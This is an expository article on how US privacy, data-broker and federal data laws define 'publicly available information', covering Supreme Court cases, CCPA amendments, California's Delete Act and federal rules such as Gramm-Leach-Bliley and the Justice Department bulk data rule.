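# How the law defines publicly available information across privacy and intelligence regimes

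## What the phrase "publicly available" decides, and where the idea comes from

Publicly available information is information that a given law treats as open to the public. The phrase, or one close to it, appears in privacy statutes, intelligence agency rules and court rulings on who may read a website. The definitions differ, as do the reasons for them. Information that meets a law's definition usually loses some protection, but which protection it loses depends on the law.

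A home address in a county deed is an ordinary example. When someone in the United States buys a house, a county office records the deed, which usually gives the buyer's name and the address. Anyone may ask to see the deed, and many counties also put their deeds on a searchable website. The address is open to the public, and lawmakers and judges use that fact for three different purposes.

The phrase "publicly available" can decide whether information is exempt from privacy duties. California's consumer privacy act excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information, so a company that copies a homeowner's address from a deed owes the homeowner none of the act's duties over it. European law has no such general exemption, so the address remains personal data no matter how many people can read it. Personal data there means information that relates to an identified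 or identifiable person.

For a government agency the label lowers the bar for collection. United States intelligence rules let analysts gather publicly available information with fewer approvals than they would need for a private message, and those rules extend the category to data that anyone can buy. (Courts have reached a similar place through the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to others.)

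The label also matters to anyone accused of breaking into a computer. If a company's software copies deeds from the county website and the county complains of unauthorised access, the company will argue that a page open to everyone needs no permission. The data firm hiQ Labs made roughly this argument against LinkedIn over public profiles. The company may defeat a hacking claim this way and still have all its privacy duties. Similarly, a location history that a company sells may count as publicly available under an intelligence agency's rules even though no member of the public could simply look it up.

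### Repeating what the state has released

The American practice of exempting public facts owes much to the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975). A television reporter in Georgia, covering a hearing over the rape and death of a 17-year-old girl, asked the clerk for the indictments, read her name in them and broadcast it later that day. Broadcasting a rape victim's name was a misdemeanour in Georgia, and the girl's father sued for invasion of privacy. The Court held that a state may not punish the accurate publication of a name taken from court records open to public inspection.

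Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, reasoned that few citizens can attend trials, so they depend on the press to report them. Privacy law had generally not covered facts of public record, because privacy interests "fade when the information involved already appears on the public record". Georgia had presumably decided that opening the record served the public, and reporters who risked a lawsuit over offensive but accurate facts would start to censor themselves. A state that wants to protect a victim must therefore keep the name out of the open file. White left open whether a state could ever punish truthful publication, and he did not address records that a state chooses to keep closed, such as juvenile court files. Most of this reasoning supports a newspaper that prints an address from a deed, though a deed is a property record and the holding covers court records.

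In *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a Florida sheriff's department wrote up a woman's report of a robbery and sexual assault, with her full name, and left it in a pressroom that anyone could enter. A trainee from a weekly newspaper copied it out, and the paper printed her name, against its own policy. A man then telephoned the woman's mother and threatened to rape her daughter again. The woman moved house, changed her number and sought police protection. The department, which had made her name available by mistake, settled for $2,500, and a jury awarded her $100,000 against the newspaper.

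The Court threw out the award. It did not think *Cox* settled the matter, since the name came from a police report and no trial had begun. Instead, it applied a test from a 1979 case, under which a state may punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance only if it needs to do so to further an interest "of the highest order". Protecting rape victims might meet that standard in another case, but Florida's law failed it here because the government had itself released the name, liability followed automatically even if the whole community already knew who the victim was, and the ban applied only to mass media and not to individuals who spread the name maliciously.

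Florida did not count police reports naming such victims among the records that people were entitled to inspect, but anyone who walked into the pressroom could read this one. The majority treated that access as enough to make the report public. White, who had written *Cox*, dissented. He thought *Cox* only stopped states from asking the press to keep secrets that the state made no effort to keep, and Florida had made an effort. Anyone drafting a definition of publicly available information has to choose between what people have a right to see and what they can actually see, and the choice matters most for leaked or mistakenly posted data.

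The test in *Florida Star* also allows some restrictions on publishing home addresses. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, a journalist wanted to publish a public official's exact home address. Daniel's Law, a New Jersey statute, shields the addresses of certain officials and of relatives who live with them. The court accepted that the address was truthful, that Kratovil had obtained it lawfully and that it bore on a matter of public concern. It still upheld the law as applied to him, because letting officials work without fear of reprisal was an interest of the highest order and the restriction was narrow. Two addresses in the same county index can therefore have very different protection against publication by a newspaper, depending on who lives there.

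### Selling it

A data broker is a business that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. It is much less clear whether the constitutional protection newspapers have also covers brokers' sales. Brokers' defenders rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011).

Vermont pharmacies sold records of which doctors prescribed which drugs. Data companies turned the records into reports and leased them to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. A 2007 state law barred pharmacies from selling the records, or letting anyone use them for marketing, without the doctor's consent. Researchers, insurers, journalists and the state could still use them. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three because it singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one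 kind of speaker.

In *Sorrell*, the Court left open whether selling data is speech, although people often cite the case for the rule that it is. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech, and that there was "a strong argument" that the prescription records qualified. He did not decide the question because the statute would fail even if the records were a mere commodity, like the beef jerky to which a lower court had compared them. He added that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances, like the federal health privacy rules, would be "quite a different case". Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, saw the statute as ordinary regulation of commerce that called for no heightened scrutiny.

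In *Sorrell*, Vermont argued that pharmacies had the records only because the law required it, so the statute merely limited access to a kind of government information. The Court disagreed because the records were privately held. For the deed, that distinction gives the county more freedom to decide what it releases than a legislature has to stop a company from passing on an address it already holds. A legislature that exempts public records from its privacy act avoids having to defend such a restriction in court. *Sorrell* does not show that the legislature would lose, and an even-handed limit on brokers would be easier to defend than Vermont's ban was.

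### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection people have when facts about them are open in principle but scattered and hard to collect. The phrase comes from the government's argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, to ask the FBI for the criminal histories of four members of a Pennsylvania family with alleged links to organised crime. The requesters sued in 1979, according to the committee, and only one of the four men was alive by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

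The FBI kept such histories, or rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. Each lists arrests, charges, convictions and sentences, most of which a court had recorded in public. The requesters argued that a man had almost no privacy interest in a list of public events. Justice John Paul Stevens called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". He saw a vast difference between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. He reasoned that the government's spending on compiling the summaries showed that the pieces were not freely available in any practical sense. Forty-seven states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were public. A computer could also keep information until a person turned 80 that people would otherwise have forgotten.

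Stevens weighed that interest only against the purpose of the Act, which is to let citizens learn what their government is up to. A private citizen's arrest record reveals almost nothing about that. The Court therefore allowed the FBI to withhold the rap sheets of private citizens as a class, without balancing the interests in each case.

This ruling is more consistent with *Cox* than it first appears. Stevens pointed out that White had said privacy interests "fade", not that they vanish, and noted that privacy under the Freedom of Information Act is a separate question from privacy under tort law or the Constitution. That separation also makes the ruling a weak general defence of obscurity, because it lets a government agency refuse to hand over a compilation but gives nobody a right to stop a private company from visiting the same courthouses and building its own.

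The Court quoted a dissent about property records by Kenneth Starr, then an appeals court judge. Starr noted that the federal housing department held data on millions of mortgages, all presumably public at county clerks' offices, and warned that the lower court's approach would require the department to release the data to anyone for any purpose. Five years later, in *United States Department of Defense v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two unions' requests for the home addresses of federal employees they represented. The Court acknowledged that telephone directories and voter lists often contain such addresses, but held that a person's interest in controlling them "does not dissolve" for that reason, and that the agencies had to withhold them.

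It is hard to say how strong that interest is. Appeals courts had called it everything from "minuscule" to "important". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the result only because precedent required it, had earlier written that releasing names and addresses to a union is far less serious than releasing a rap sheet. Obscurity is a matter of degree, and the cases give no way to measure it. It also depends on how hard it is to search, so it can disappear without any change in the law.

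### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a different account in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it. To judge whether a flow of information respects privacy, one asks whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor will use the information for treatment. Selling it to an employer would break the norms of medicine.

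Counties record deeds so that buyers and lenders can check who owns a piece of land, and a title searcher uses them for that purpose. The purpose does not cover someone who combines the address with the owner's daily movements and sells the result to a stalker, even if all of that information was public. Using Nissenbaum's approach, one can explain why this is wrong without claiming that the address was ever secret.

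Contextual integrity makes the recipient and the terms of the exchange central, which is nearly the reverse of how the Freedom of Information Act works. Under *Reporters Committee*, the requester's identity and purpose generally do not count. In the 1994 case, the unions had no stronger claim to the list than advertisers, who could have asked for it too.

The usual objection is that such norms are too vague to administer. People disagree about whether a post on a social network is more like a remark in a café or a letter to a newspaper, and a new technology may have no settled norm at all. A company needs to know whether copying a page is lawful before it does so, and a publisher who faces damages under an uncertain standard will stay silent, as White feared in *Cox*. Also, if norms come from practice, enough copying might eventually make copying normal. Nissenbaum answers that established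 norms have only a presumption in their favour, and that one should test both old and new practices against the values and purposes of the setting. This addresses the worry that copying could become acceptable through habit, but it does little for the official who has to apply the test, since people disagree about values and purposes too. A rule that depends only on whether a record is in a government file is much easier to apply, but it treats a title searcher the same as someone who supplies information to a stalker.

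### How software reads public pages

In 1989, assembling a person's history from public records took time, travel and help from clerks. Much of that work can now be done by scraping, the automated extraction and storage of information from web pages. If a county has a searchable deed site, a scraper can send one query after another and save every result.

Website operators can resist the collection of their pages with a gate, a technical barrier such as a login that visitors must pass before they can read a page. They can also use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors not to fetch certain pages. Software can ignore that request, whereas a gate withholds the page from anyone without a password or some way around it.

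Data brokers may combine scraped addresses with purchase histories and other records and sell the resulting profiles. AI developers use scraped pages to train models. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gets better at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. The finished model may retain passages or facts from the pages in a form that users can extract, which researchers call memorisation, but it is not a searchable copy of them. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks, such as browsing and buying, on a user's instruction. It might open a single deed because its user wants to know who owns the house next door, and it can also read password-protected pages if the user gives it the password.

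## California and other state consumer privacy laws

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which the legislature passed in 2018, lets residents ask a business what personal information it holds about them, require it to correct or delete some of that information, and tell it to stop selling the information or sharing it for targeted advertising. Residents can also limit what a business does with sensitive information, such as their health, religion, immigration status or precise location. The act applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above about $25 million and those that trade in personal information on a large scale.

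The act defines personal information as roughly anything that a business could reasonably link to a particular person or household. Section 1798.140(v)(2) of the state's Civil Code excludes publicly available information and truthful information of public concern, so residents have none of the act's rights over either. Publicly available information also cannot count as sensitive, so a woman who mentions her union membership in an open post cannot limit how a business uses that information. The business still has its usual duties for everything else in her file.

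The right to delete has so far been narrower than the others. It covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, so a company that obtained someone's details from a third party could refuse to delete them even if they were private. SB 923, a 2026 bill, extends the right to cover information about the consumer that a business collected from any source. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, lists it among the bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026), from the state privacy agency CalPrivacy, describes the wider right as covering all "non-exempt" personal information. The definition of publicly available information will therefore matter more from January, because a company that has scraped someone's details will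 often have to delete them on request unless it can show that they were publicly available.

### What counts as publicly available

AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) reproduces the current wording, which dates from 2024, in an online archive of AI legislation. The simplest clause covers information "lawfully made available from federal, state, or local government records", so it exempts an address copied from a county deed, whatever the company's purpose. The word "lawfully" favours what people have a right to see over what they can in fact see, the choice that divided the justices in *Florida Star*. A company that copied a police report left in view by mistake would have trouble relying on this clause, even though the newspaper in *Florida Star* won on constitutional grounds.

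Information from outside government files is publicly available if a business "has a reasonable basis to believe" that the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made it available to the general public. Public social media posts and newspaper articles are obvious examples. The act does not define widely distributed media, so it is unclear whether a forum with two hundred readers qualifies.

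This test protects a business that makes a reasonable mistake. *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presents the arguments for and against a bill to remove it. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, called the test subjective and argued that whether someone has published a fact does not depend on a data broker's opinion. A coalition of business associations answered that the test is objective and that a company cannot investigate every disclosure years afterwards. The coalition is right about the wording, since a sincere belief with no basis would fail the test. But Consumer Reports has a practical point, because a business that decides an item is public can leave it out of its response to an access request, and the person may never learn that the business held a belief they could challenge.

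The most troublesome clause exempts information that a person received from the consumer and then made public or passed on, unless the consumer had limited it to "a specific audience". Under the act, a "person" can be a corporation. Read literally, the clause would let a shop pass a customer's address to a data broker, and the address would become publicly available because the customer never told the shop not to share it. Consumer Reports warned that this could "swallow the whole of CCPA".

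That reading is probably wrong, because the act gives consumers a right to opt out of the sale of their information, and that right would have almost no effect if silence had already made the information public. In both of the business coalition's own examples, a professional association's public member directory and a published list of conference speakers, the recipient published the information to everyone. A court could read the clause to require such publication and still cover both examples, but the clause does not mention the general public.

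*What Is "Publicly Available Information" Under the CCPA?*, a guide from the compliance company TrueVault, suggests that the words about a specific audience may put a post on a private account outside the exemption. That seems right, though it leaves open how small an audience has to be. The campaign group Oakland Privacy objected that the clause assumes privacy settings are clear enough for people to express what they want. It thought young people, older people and those with limited English would often fail to do so.

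The act separately exempts truthful information of public concern that a business obtained lawfully, even if the information is not public. The wording closely follows the constitutional test in *Florida Star*, and TrueVault plausibly explains the exemption as a way to avoid a conflict with free speech. Without it, a politician might ask a newspaper company to delete its notes about a bribe. The act does not define "public concern", and a data broker might try to apply the phrase to much more than news.

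Finally, "publicly available" does not include biometric information that a business collects about a consumer without the consumer's knowledge. Biometric information means physical or behavioural characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity. The exclusion does not cover biometric information collected with the consumer's knowledge but without their consent.

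### How the definition grew

The 2018 version of the exemption covered only government records, and information stopped counting as publicly available if a business used it for a purpose "not compatible with the purpose for which the data is maintained". A title searcher could have relied on the exemption for a deed, while a company that used the same deed to build marketing profiles might have lost it. This condition was close to Nissenbaum's idea that information carries the norms of its setting. It also had the weakness her critics point to, because the act gave no guidance on which purposes were compatible. The exemption was also poorly drafted and included the ungrammatical phrase "if any conditions associated with such information".

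California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 874* (2019) removed the compatible-use test. The governor approved the bill in October 2019, and consumers' rights under the CCPA began on January 1, 2020, so the test was gone before anyone could rely on it. For the next three years, the exemption covered little beyond government records, which qualified regardless of how they were used.

In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act. It created the privacy agency and the category of sensitive information. It also added the reasonable-basis clause, the clause on information passed on by others and the exemption for matters of public concern. These three provisions applied from 2023. The act therefore gave consumers new rights but removed some information from protection. *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's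 analysis of a later bill, describes the wider definition of publicly available information as a reduction in privacy protection. Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend the act by majority vote, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting consumers' rights.

### AB 1008 and the attempt to exclude scraping

AB 1008 began as a bill to protect the western Joshua tree, but in June 2024 its author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replaced the contents with amendments to the CCPA. The June 10 draft, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), would have stopped treating information as publicly available if anyone had collected it from websites with "automated mass data extraction techniques", even if it came from government records. If a data company had scraped a county's entire deed site, every address in it would have become personal information, although an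 address copied from the site by hand would have stayed exempt.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), Bauer-Kahan's explanation relied heavily on data breaches. She cited a leak of more than 26 billion records in January 2024 and the 2017 Equifax breach, which exposed the details of 147 million people. Much stolen data ends up online, where AI developers may scrape it for training. Breaches are weak support for this clause, though, because the existing definition already excludes most stolen records, since nobody lawfully makes them available to the public. A developer that scrapes millions of pages without checking them, then claims it reasonably believed all of them were lawfully made public, is a harder case. The draft would have settled it by removing the exemption from everything the developer scraped.

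Opponents, including associations of estate agents, title companies, insurers and advertisers, argued that information in the public domain "does not suddenly become nonpublic" because of how someone reads it, and that the clause would violate the First Amendment right to receive and distribute information. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the clause, though the committee's analysis does not give her reasons. The objection has some force, since a person's interest in a single address hardly depends on whether software copied it. But the clause was aimed at the quantity of information collected, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Reporters Committee* that compiling scattered public facts can harm privacy in a way that each fact alone does not.

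The other half of the bill survived in a different form. The June draft listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks", the internal numbers that training adjusts, among the formats in which personal information can exist. The industry associations said that weights are mathematical values containing no personal data, and that a company could not search them to answer an access or deletion request. Bauer-Kahan replied that a language model works partly as compression, so a business could use one to send personal information to a buyer as it might send a compressed spreadsheet. She nevertheless accepted wording based on a system's output rather than its contents, and the enacted list instead includes "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

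The California Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto even this version in *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), calling the bill's account of formats inaccurate. In a letter, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024) pointed to a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, which had concluded that large language models do not store personal data. FPF did not endorse that view, and the Hamburg paper concerned European law. Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, and it has applied since January 2025.

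Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised the privacy agency's board that AB 1008 restated existing law. In her view, businesses already had to honour opt-outs and respond to access, deletion and correction requests when the information was in an AI system. She also described the bill's reorganisation of the "publicly available" clauses as "non-substantive". On that reading, AB 1008 is not a general rule against training on public data. An address that a developer took from a deed is still exempt when a model outputs it, but a phone number from a private message is personal information, and the act applies even if the developer holds only the model. The amendment does not specify how a developer should delete one person's number from a trained model, or whether blocking the output would be enough.

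### One photograph, three stages

Suppose a woman in Fresno posts a portrait of herself on a profile that anyone can open. Because she has made the photograph available to the general public, a company that copies it has no duties to her under the CCPA for that copy. She cannot make the company delete it or stop selling it. Under the clause on information passed on by others, the same is true if a friend downloads the picture and posts it on another open page, because she never restricted the audience.

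If she then makes her profile private, the act does not specify whether she regains control over copies already in circulation. The business coalition argues that information must remain available once someone has lawfully made it public. Because the statute refers in the present tense to information that "is" lawfully made available, she has an argument for control over copies that a company makes after the change, but a much weaker one for copies it already has.

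The law treats the portrait differently if a company turns it into a face template, a set of measurements that software can use to recognise her in other pictures. The template is biometric information, and it is not publicly available if the company collected it without her knowledge. The act defines collection broadly, as obtaining information "by any means", which weakens any argument the company might make that it created the template rather than collected it. The act's examples of biometric information also include images of a face from which software can extract a template. On that reading, the portrait itself is biometric information once a company intends to use it to identify her, so the same file may be exempt in a stock-photo collection but protected in a face-search database. Purpose therefore still matters for faces, although AB 874 removed it from the rule for government records.

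TrueVault suggests that a notice in a social media company's privacy policy could give her the necessary knowledge. That is doubtful even for a site she uses, since many people never read such policies, and much more doubtful for a scraping company she has never heard of. If she did not know, the template is both personal information and sensitive information. She can ask to see it, limit its use and stop its sale, and from January she can have it deleted even though the company did not get it from her. However, the company did not need her consent to make the template, and she can use these rights only if she finds out that the company exists.

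### Inferences, combined data and other states

The CCPA also counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour or similar traits. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that this applies even when the inferences are based on public facts. Under his reading, a business that guesses from a property record that the owner is about to divorce has to disclose the guess, though it may withhold the record. The privacy agency took a similar approach in a 2025 settlement with Background Alert, a data broker that drew inferences from public records. Neither has the authority of a court ruling, since attorney general opinions are advisory and the settlement ended the case without a trial.

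Under California's definition, a company can combine a person's deeds, court filings and public posts into one file and still treat every item as exempt if it infers nothing from them. The definition therefore does not protect practical obscurity, the privacy people have when public information about them is scattered or hard to find.

According to the committee's analysis of AB 1542, 19 other states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by April 2026. The committee considered 17 of them more protective than California's, mostly because they require consent before a company sells or shares sensitive data. Maryland prohibits sharing such data altogether. These stronger rules still depend on each state's definition of public information, and those definitions differ subtly.

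Virginia's 2021 act also exempts information if a business has a reasonable basis to believe that someone the consumer told made it available to the general public, "unless the consumer has restricted the information to a specific audience". A shop's private sale of a customer list would not meet that test, so Virginia avoids the problem that Consumer Reports found in California's wording. Colorado's act, from the same year, is narrower. Besides government records, it exempts only what a company reasonably believes "the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public". It has no separate clause for the media or for people the consumer told. If a friend posts the woman's portrait without asking her, the picture may be exempt in Virginia but count as personal data in Colorado.

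### Free speech and the attempt to narrow the exemption

The 2026 version of Senator Aisha Wahab's SB 435 would have narrowed California's definition of publicly available information by deleting the clause on information passed on by others and the words "a business has a reasonable basis to believe". Government records would have stayed exempt, as would information that the consumer or widely distributed media had actually made public.

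The business coalition argued that a person's privacy interest shrinks once information lawfully enters the public sphere, while the public's interest in using it grows. People have a First Amendment right to receive information as well as to publish it, and the coalition doubted that a general interest in consumer privacy could justify restricting either right. It relied on *Sorrell* for the rule that creating and disseminating information is speech. It also predicted that companies would face liability for facts they could not have known, such as an agency's failure to redact a record properly before releasing it.

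The committee's staff answered that Vermont's law in *Sorrell* had singled out marketing, whereas SB 435 drew no distinction based on content or viewpoint. This reads the case fairly but does not show that a neutral law would be upheld. The staff also wrote that the public's right of access to government information does not guarantee "the ability to monetize personal information". This reply is weaker, because newspapers also sell information and keep their constitutional protection. The bill's best defence is that it would have banned very little. Companies could still have collected and published the reclassified information, subject to duties such as honouring an opt-out, and the exemption for matters of public concern would still have protected reporting.

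Critics of the exemption also reject its premise. The committee quoted the law professor Daniel Solove, who argues that people rely on obscurity as well as secrecy, and that scattered data becomes less private when it is made easy to find. His argument would justify a much broader change than SB 435, which left property records and public posts outside the act no matter how many a company collected.

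An earlier version of the bill failed in an Assembly committee in July 2025. The revised version passed that committee by nine votes to six in June 2026, but LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB435*, shows that the Appropriations Committee held it on August 13. Newsom later vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information. The ban would not have covered a sensitive fact that someone had posted openly, because the act does not treat such a fact as personal information.

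## Data broker laws and federal data rules

People-search sites sell profiles of private individuals, which typically list their home address, age, phone numbers, relatives and court cases. Much of this information comes from government files, so a privacy law's exemption for public records determines how much of the business the law can reach. California's Delete Act, a 2023 statute on data brokers, is a good test of the effect because it lets residents send a single deletion request that covers every registered broker.

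The CCPA's narrower right to delete had little effect on brokers, partly because, as the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse points out, people rarely know which brokers have their details.

### One request to every broker

The Delete Act created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which CalPrivacy runs. Residents could submit deletion requests from January 1, 2026, and brokers had to start acting on them on August 1. A broker must check the platform at least once every 45 days and delete all of a requester's personal information within 45 days of receiving the request. If the broker cannot verify the request, it must instead stop selling or sharing that person's information.

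According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the platform hashes whatever a resident enters, turning an email address, for example, into a string of characters that is very hard to convert back. Brokers therefore don't receive a new list of names and phone numbers. The same address always produces the same string, so a broker can hash its own records and look for matches. It may find no match if it identifies a resident only by an old email address that the resident did not enter. A broker that deletes someone's details and later buys them again has to delete them again in the next cycle.

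In June 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) counted 581 registered brokers, the most since the registry opened in 2020, and by July there were more than 600. About 300,000 Californians had signed up for the platform by June. That number had passed 500,000 by August 25, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). None of these figures measures how many records brokers have deleted.

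Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, a law firm's guide, lists fines of $200 a day for failing to register and $200 a day per consumer for failing to process deletion requests. A broker that ignored 10,000 valid requests would owe $2 million for each day of delay. Penalties for registration failures have been much smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that one Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late. That equals 182 days of fines at the daily rate.

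CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warned brokers in September that mistakes in a registration, even honest ones, also cost $200 a day. Each broker must disclose whether it shared data with or sold data to developers of generative AI, among other recipients, in the past year. A resident can therefore find out that a broker supplies AI developers before deciding whether to use the platform.

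### What a people-search site may keep

The Delete Act uses the CCPA's definitions, including its definition of personal information (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1798.99.80*), so it also excludes publicly available information.

Suppose a people-search site has a profile of the woman in Fresno who posted her portrait, and she sends a deletion request through the platform. The site must delete a mobile number it bought from an app company, her location history and its estimate of her income. It may keep the address it copied from her deed, a lawsuit from county court files and the portrait from her open page. Strangers can still use the site to find out where she lives and what she looks like, which may be what she wanted to prevent.

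Whether the site has to delete an item depends on where it got it. If it also bought her address from a shop's customer list, that copy is probably personal information that the site has to delete, but the site still has her address as long as it keeps the copy from the deed. A broker that wants to keep as much as possible should therefore record where it got every item, because without that record it will find it harder to show a reasonable basis for believing that an address was public.

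The act also lets brokers keep some information that is personal. Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of data broker deletion-processing and access obligations* lists the CCPA sections that contain these exceptions, one of which protects the exercise of free speech. A people-search site might argue that its profiles are speech, but the Delete Act allows a broker to use information kept under an exception only for the excepted purpose, and never for marketing. Publicly available information has no such restriction. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse says that a broker relying on an exemption must report the denial and name the provision it used. A broker might argue that it has nothing to report about an address taken from a deed, because the address was never personal information.

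The borrowed definition also affects who has to register, because only a business that sells personal information is a data broker under the act. A company that sells only unaltered county records is therefore not a data broker, however many people those records cover. Background Alert had to register because it sold inferences as well as records.

### Registries in other states

Vermont passed the first state registry law for data brokers in 2018. The law covers names, addresses, dates of birth and similar details that a business organises for sale, and it excludes publicly available information only to the extent that it relates to someone's business or profession. A site that sells home addresses from deeds therefore has to register in Vermont, though it might not have to in California.

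Registration does much less for Vermont residents, however. The state's 2018 law required brokers to pay a small annual fee and describe any opt-outs they offered, but it gave people no right to have their information deleted. A broad definition is easier to defend when brokers only have to register. In April 2026 testimony to Vermont legislators on bill H.211, Zwicky cited consistency and clarity as reasons for using CCPA definitions (*California Delete Act Exemptions*, 2026). If Vermont adopted California's definition of personal information, some sellers of public records could drop off its registry.

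Texas's 2023 data broker law exempts all publicly available information. It also exempts inferences drawn exclusively from several independent public sources, unless they reveal sensitive data. CalPrivacy's theory about Background Alert would be much harder to use in Texas, because a company could combine public records to infer who someone's associates are and sell that inference without the law covering the records or the inference.

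New Jersey's data broker law took effect in June 2026. It bans the sale of sensitive personal data without permission, with a penalty of up to $50,000 per record (Kalau, 2026, *New Jersey's new data broker law*). Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reported that regulators had postponed registration until spring and, while enforcing the ban, would consider complaints that the law is unclear. Companies that sell voter data to campaigns want lawmakers to amend the law, Greenwood (2026) reported in September in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'*.

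### Three federal definitions

The oldest of the federal definitions is in the privacy rule under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial institutions. Banks and similar companies generally have to let customers opt out before sharing "nonpublic personal information" with unaffiliated firms. Information is publicly available if the institution has a reasonable basis to believe it is lawfully available to the general public from government records, widely distributed media or legally required disclosures.

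California's act uses nearly the same words but, unlike the federal rule, does not specify what a business must do to have a reasonable basis. Under the federal rule, an institution must have taken steps to determine that the information is of a type available to the public and, if people can keep that type of information private, that this customer has not done so. A bank can treat a mortgage as public if it has determined that the county where the mortgage would be recorded puts such details on the public record. It can treat a phone number as public if it found the number in a telephone book or the customer said it was not unlisted. Adding these steps to the CCPA would have partly met Consumer Reports' objection to the test.

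The rule counts a website as widely distributed media if the general public can access it without restriction. A password or fee does not make a site restricted as long as anyone can get access, so a newspaper behind a paywall qualifies.

Gramm-Leach-Bliley also protects some collections of public facts. A bank's list of the names and street addresses of everyone with more than $500,000 in savings is nonpublic, even if every address is in the phone book, because the bank used private information to choose whom to include. Being on such a list can reveal something about a person that the address alone does not. This protection is narrower than practical obscurity, since it would not cover a list that the bank compiled entirely from public sources without revealing who its customers are.

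The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (2024) bans data brokers from selling or otherwise providing sensitive data about Americans to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies they control. Sensitive data includes health, biometric and precise location data, and private messages. The act exempts brokers to the extent that they publish or make available "news or information that is available to the general public", including information from books, telephone directories, broadcasts and websites open to everyone without restriction.

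The exemption's wording does not require the information to have become public lawfully, so a broker could argue that it covers medical records that hackers stole and posted on an open site. A court might well reject that argument, given the act's purpose. The exemption also has no reasonable-basis test, so it would not protect a broker who honestly but wrongly believed the information was available to the public.

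The Justice Department's bulk data rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has applied since April 2025 and is more carefully drafted. It bars Americans from selling or licensing bulk sensitive data to buyers linked to six countries, the four above plus Cuba and Venezuela. Data counts as bulk when it covers more than 1,000 people for biometric identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial data, and 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers. The rule covers data even if it is encrypted or the names have been removed.

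Sensitive personal data under this rule excludes data that is "lawfully available to the public" from a government record, such as a court file, or in widely distributed media. The rule's example of such media is sources that are generally available through "unrestricted and open-access repositories". A site that charges a fee fits this description less easily than it fits the Gramm-Leach-Bliley definition. The data must also be public at the time of the transaction, so a seller cannot rely on a page having once been open. California's act, by contrast, is unclear about old copies of a profile that someone later made private.

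Public data does not count towards the thresholds either, so a company could sell a file of ten million court records to a Chinese buyer without reaching any of them. One argument for this exemption is that a foreign intelligence service can read American court websites for itself, so a ban would achieve little. But a broker saves the buyer the work of finding, cleaning and matching the records, and so removes their practical obscurity. The exemption makes more sense for single records that are easy to look up than for large matched files.

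The rule can also apply to AI models. In one of its examples, a developer trains a chatbot on bulk health data, which the chatbot can reproduce when prompted. The developer may not license the chatbot to a buyer linked to one of the six countries if the developer knows or should know that the buyer could extract the data. California law similarly refers to AI systems capable of outputting personal information. If the health data came from lawful, open web pages, the rule's exclusion for public data would apply.

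### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates public facts according to how companies use them. Roughly, information from a consumer reporting agency about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life counts as a consumer report if a company uses it, expects to use it or collected it to help decide whether the person gets credit, insurance, a job or similar benefits. The definition covers "any information", with no exception for public records.

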